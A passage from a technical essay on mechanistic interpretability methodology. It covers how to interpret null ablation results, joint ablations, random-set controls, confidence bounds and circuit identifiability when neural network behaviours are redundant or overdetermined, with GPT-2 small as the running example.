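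Reaching such verdicts for a real network takes a lot of computation. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) applied the modified definition to the inputs of neural networks, not their internal parts. In 68.7% of the test cases, the prediction had more than one minimal cause. The exact search handled up to 28 variables in three minutes, far fewer than GPT-2 small's 144 heads. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) replaces exhaustive search with random sampling of candidate causes and backgrounds. This method scales further, but it can miss a dependence that appears in only a few backgrounds.

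### What a list of null results rules out

These theories undermine premise 1, but under them a component does not count as a cause merely because removing it had no effect. Removing an irrelevant head would also have no effect. To call a component a cause, a researcher needs evidence that it makes a difference against some other background, or that it belongs to a set that sustains the behaviour.

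The null results are still causal evidence, since each one reports what the model did under an intervention. Together they rule out any explanation in which every route to the behaviour passes through one of the tested components. A AND B, for example, predicts that the behaviour will fail after either removal. Several other explanations remain:

| Why no single ablation destroys the behaviour | Evidence for this explanation |
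|---|---|
| Several sets of components are each sufficient | Different sets each sustain the behaviour, and all are active in the normal run |
| Later components compensate | An effect appears when the researcher freezes them, and a joint ablation destroys the behaviour |
| Many components contribute a little | Small effects on a continuous metric add up to the joint effect |
| Different prompts need different components | Single ablations destroy the behaviour on individual prompts |
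| The metric is insensitive | A component known to matter also shows no effect |
| The components are the wrong units | Deleting one direction, spread over many components, destroys the behaviour |
| The mechanism lies outside the search | The behaviour survives when the researcher ablates all the tested components together |

An average over prompts can hide components that are each necessary on only some prompts. If ten heads are each necessary on a different tenth of the prompts, ablating any one of them lowers accuracy only from 100% to 90%, even though every prompt has a necessary head.

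A positive control shows whether the experiment could have detected a necessary component. In the indirect-object study, ablating the first MLP block impaired GPT-2 small, which makes the null results for the other eleven blocks more credible. However, a large effect in the control does not show that the experiment can detect small ones.

Researchers also need an upper bound on each single effect, because failing to detect an effect is different from showing that it is small. Suppose ablating a head changes the answer on none of $n$ randomly chosen prompts. With confidence $1-\alpha$, the true share of prompts on which it would change the answer is at most

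$$u = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

For 100 prompts and 95% confidence, $u$ is 3.0%. A claim about all 144 heads needs a stricter standard because 144 tests give more chances of error. Dividing $\alpha$ by 144 raises $u$ to 7.7% for 100 prompts, and testing 1,000 prompts lowers it to 0.8%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) provides bounds that remain valid when researchers use early results to decide what to test next, and applies them to indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small.

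How small the bound must be depends on what the researcher wants to rule out. If ablating 20 heads together lowers the logit difference by 10, individual effects of 0.5 each would explain the whole drop. To show that the joint effect is larger than the sum of the individual effects, the researcher must show that the individual effects average less than 0.5.

A joint ablation then shows that the tested components matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from neuroscience. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in both halves of its motor cortex predicts that movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. The first result alone could have meant that the activity in the silenced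 half had some unrelated source. Together, the results suggest that either half can maintain the movement plan and that the intact half helps restore the other.

The joint ablation needs a comparison with random sets of the same size, drawn from the same layers and the same types of component. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns models' explanations of their own answers, recommends reporting the effect of the target intervention minus the effect of a matched control:

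$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

Finally, the researcher can ablate the whole group and then restore some or all of it. This helps because general damage from an ablation can destroy a behaviour but is unlikely to bring back the right answer across many prompts. Restoring parts of the group also helps identify its structure, since A OR B needs only one input while the two-of-three circuit needs two.

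### Could any behaviour count as distributed?

Removing enough of any network will break it. A researcher who finds no single necessary component could therefore remove larger and larger sets of components until the behaviour fails, then call the behaviour distributed. If this method can always produce that conclusion, the claim that the behaviour is distributed is unfalsifiable.

This matters in practice because researchers also often cite redundancy to explain why a circuit does badly on the tests. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. They attribute this partly to distributed representations and redundant pathways, which may be right. A poorly chosen circuit would also fall short, however, so the shortfall is not by itself evidence of redundancy.

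A claim about a particular set is falsifiable if the researcher specifies the set before testing it on new prompts. In the earlier example, 20 heads each add 0.5 to the logit difference, and removing ten of them lowers it from 5 to 0. If there are 144 heads in total and the other 124 do nothing for this task, a random ten would include 1.4 of the 20 on average, and removing them would lower the difference to about 4.3. A random set would need about 72 heads to do as much damage as the chosen ten. The claim that the chosen heads are special would fail if removing random sets of ten did similar damage.

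The random set must go through the same test as the chosen set. *MechRL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to find circuits, replaces each circuit with a random one of the same size and checks that the random circuit can't reproduce the behaviour. This is a good control for sufficiency, but to support a claim about necessity, the researcher has to *ablate* the random set and show that the behaviour survives.

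A second check is to test the ablated model on other behaviours. If it also stops writing grammatically or doing arithmetic correctly, the ablation is weak evidence about the behaviour in question, even if ablating random sets of components does less damage.

These replies work less well for the claim that an effect is spread evenly over the whole network. If all 144 heads contributed equally, ablating a random set would do as much damage as ablating any chosen set of the same size, so the comparison could not distinguish an evenly spread mechanism from general damage. The researcher would have to show that the network can still do other tasks, or find a direction that carries the effect across all the heads. Without such evidence, calling the effect "distributed throughout the network" adds little to the observation that the network fails once enough heads are ablated.

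### Necessity as an entry requirement

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for grading claims about circuits, requires evidence of necessity before a claim counts as causal. The site names no author and lists its last update as 16 May 2026. Its *Verdicts* page sets out five tiers, from lowest to highest: proposed, causally suggestive, mechanistically supported, triangulated and validated. To move from proposed to causally suggestive, a claim needs evidence that ablating the proposed mechanism changes the behaviour more than ablating a random set of the same size. To be mechanistically supported, it also needs evidence of sufficiency, specificity to the behaviour and consistent results.

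Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I1 — Necessity* page requires at least two ablation methods and at least 30 to 50 prompts. These requirements are useful because the choice of replacement value can create an apparent effect. They also allow for distributed mechanisms, because the proposed mechanism can be a set. In A OR B, for example, a researcher who proposes {A, B} passes because ablating both components removes the effect.

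A researcher who proposes only A does not pass, even if restoring A in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back every time. The claim stays in the lowest tier, along with claims based only on probes. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2* page describes leaving that tier as moving "from correlation to causation". This puts the line between the two in the wrong place, because restoring A is as much an intervention as ablating it. Restoring A shows that it can cause the behaviour when B is absent, which a correlation could not show.

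The framework's own page on Mackie, *A10 — Regularity / INUS Conditions*, gives a more suitable standard. It proposes finding all the minimal sufficient sets and testing whether each component is necessary within them, citing the backup name movers as a reason. The software for this test does not yet exist. The page also describes a component that belongs to only one minimal sufficient set as a critical point of failure with no backup. This is false for A OR B, where A belongs only to {A} but B is a complete backup for it.

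Necessity is a reasonable requirement for claiming that a model *relies on* a mechanism, since a model does not rely on something it can do without. But it is too strict a requirement for claiming that a component helped produce an answer.

### Which circuit is the right one?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats redundancy as a problem of identifiability, meaning whether only one explanation fits the evidence. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. When they used a common analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons, regions of its brain seemed to respond.

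Some false findings in interpretability have similar statistical causes, but the paper considers overdetermination a deeper problem. If several mechanisms are each sufficient, several incompatible circuits can fit the same results. The paper demonstrates this with a network whose input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is $A$ OR $B$. The researcher chooses among four circuits: the empty circuit, {A}, {B} and {A, B}.

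In a faithfulness test, the researcher sets everything outside the circuit to 0 and compares the circuit's output with the full network's. The empty circuit fails whenever $X = 1$, but {A}, {B} and {A, B} match the full network on every input. Preferring smaller circuits leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. No further preference for simplicity can break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

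More interventions resolve the problem. The paper's proof sets one component to 1 when the input is 0. The full network then outputs 1, but the circuit without that component outputs 0, so only {A, B} matches the network in every case.

Ordinary ablations would also have been enough. The table compares the outputs when $X = 1$:

| | No ablation | A ablated | B ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
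| Circuit {A} | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit {B} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit {A, B} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If {A} were the whole mechanism, ablating A would stop the behaviour. It does not, so {A} is at best part of the mechanism, and the same reasoning applies to {B}. The null results therefore rule out {A} and {B} as complete circuits, which makes "no single component is necessary" a finding about how the network works rather than a failure to choose between two explanations.

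This works because the example lists every relevant component in advance. If a third component outside the list also copied the input, ablating A and B together would leave the behaviour intact, and the researcher would have to search further. The paper acknowledges that finding interventions that separate the pathways in larger networks is an open problem. It recommends reporting all the circuits that fit, instead of choosing one, until researchers find such interventions.

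The paper also distinguishes claims about an intervention's effect from claims about a mechanism's location, which researchers often conflate. A fully specified intervention has a definite effect that researchers can estimate. Claiming that a component with a large effect is *the* location of a mechanism requires more evidence, because other pathways might perform the same function. By the same reasoning, a component with no measured effect may still be part of the mechanism.

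Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, found that none of ten interpretability papers had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. They ask researchers to list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. For a distributed effect, the assumptions would include that the search covered all the relevant components, that the replacement values carried no information about the task, and that adding components never stops the behaviour. A researcher can test the first by ablating every component in the search at once.

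### Wording the claim

Joshi and colleagues found that researchers often describe patching results with phrases such as "the circuit", which can imply that no other circuit would work. Claims about distributed effects also need careful wording. The examples below use invented numbers and assume that the researcher also states the prompts, metric and replacement value.

| Evidence | Wording that it supports |
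|---|---|
| Single ablations with no detected effect | "We did not detect an effect of ablating any one head." |
| The same, with a positive control and an upper bound | "Ablating any one of the 144 heads changes the answer on at most 1% of prompts." |
| A joint ablation that does more damage than matched random sets | "The model needs at least some of these 12 heads, but it can do without any one of them." |
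| The same, with other tasks intact and a successful restoration | "These 12 heads jointly support this behaviour, and no single head is necessary." |
| An effect that appears only when later heads are frozen, and a joint ablation that destroys the behaviour | "This head contributes to the answer, and later heads compensate when we remove it." |
| Two separate sets, both active in the normal run, each able to sustain the behaviour without the other | "Either set is enough, so the behaviour is overdetermined." |

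None of this evidence supports the claim that a head plays no role, or the claim that the behaviour has no cause. To establish the first claim, a researcher would have to test the head against many backgrounds, including ones in which its possible substitutes are missing.

The results of the indirect-object study support the claim that GPT-2 small needs at least some of its last eleven MLP blocks for the task but can do without any single one. They do not show that these blocks are specific to the task, since removing eleven of the model's twelve MLP blocks would probably damage almost everything it does.
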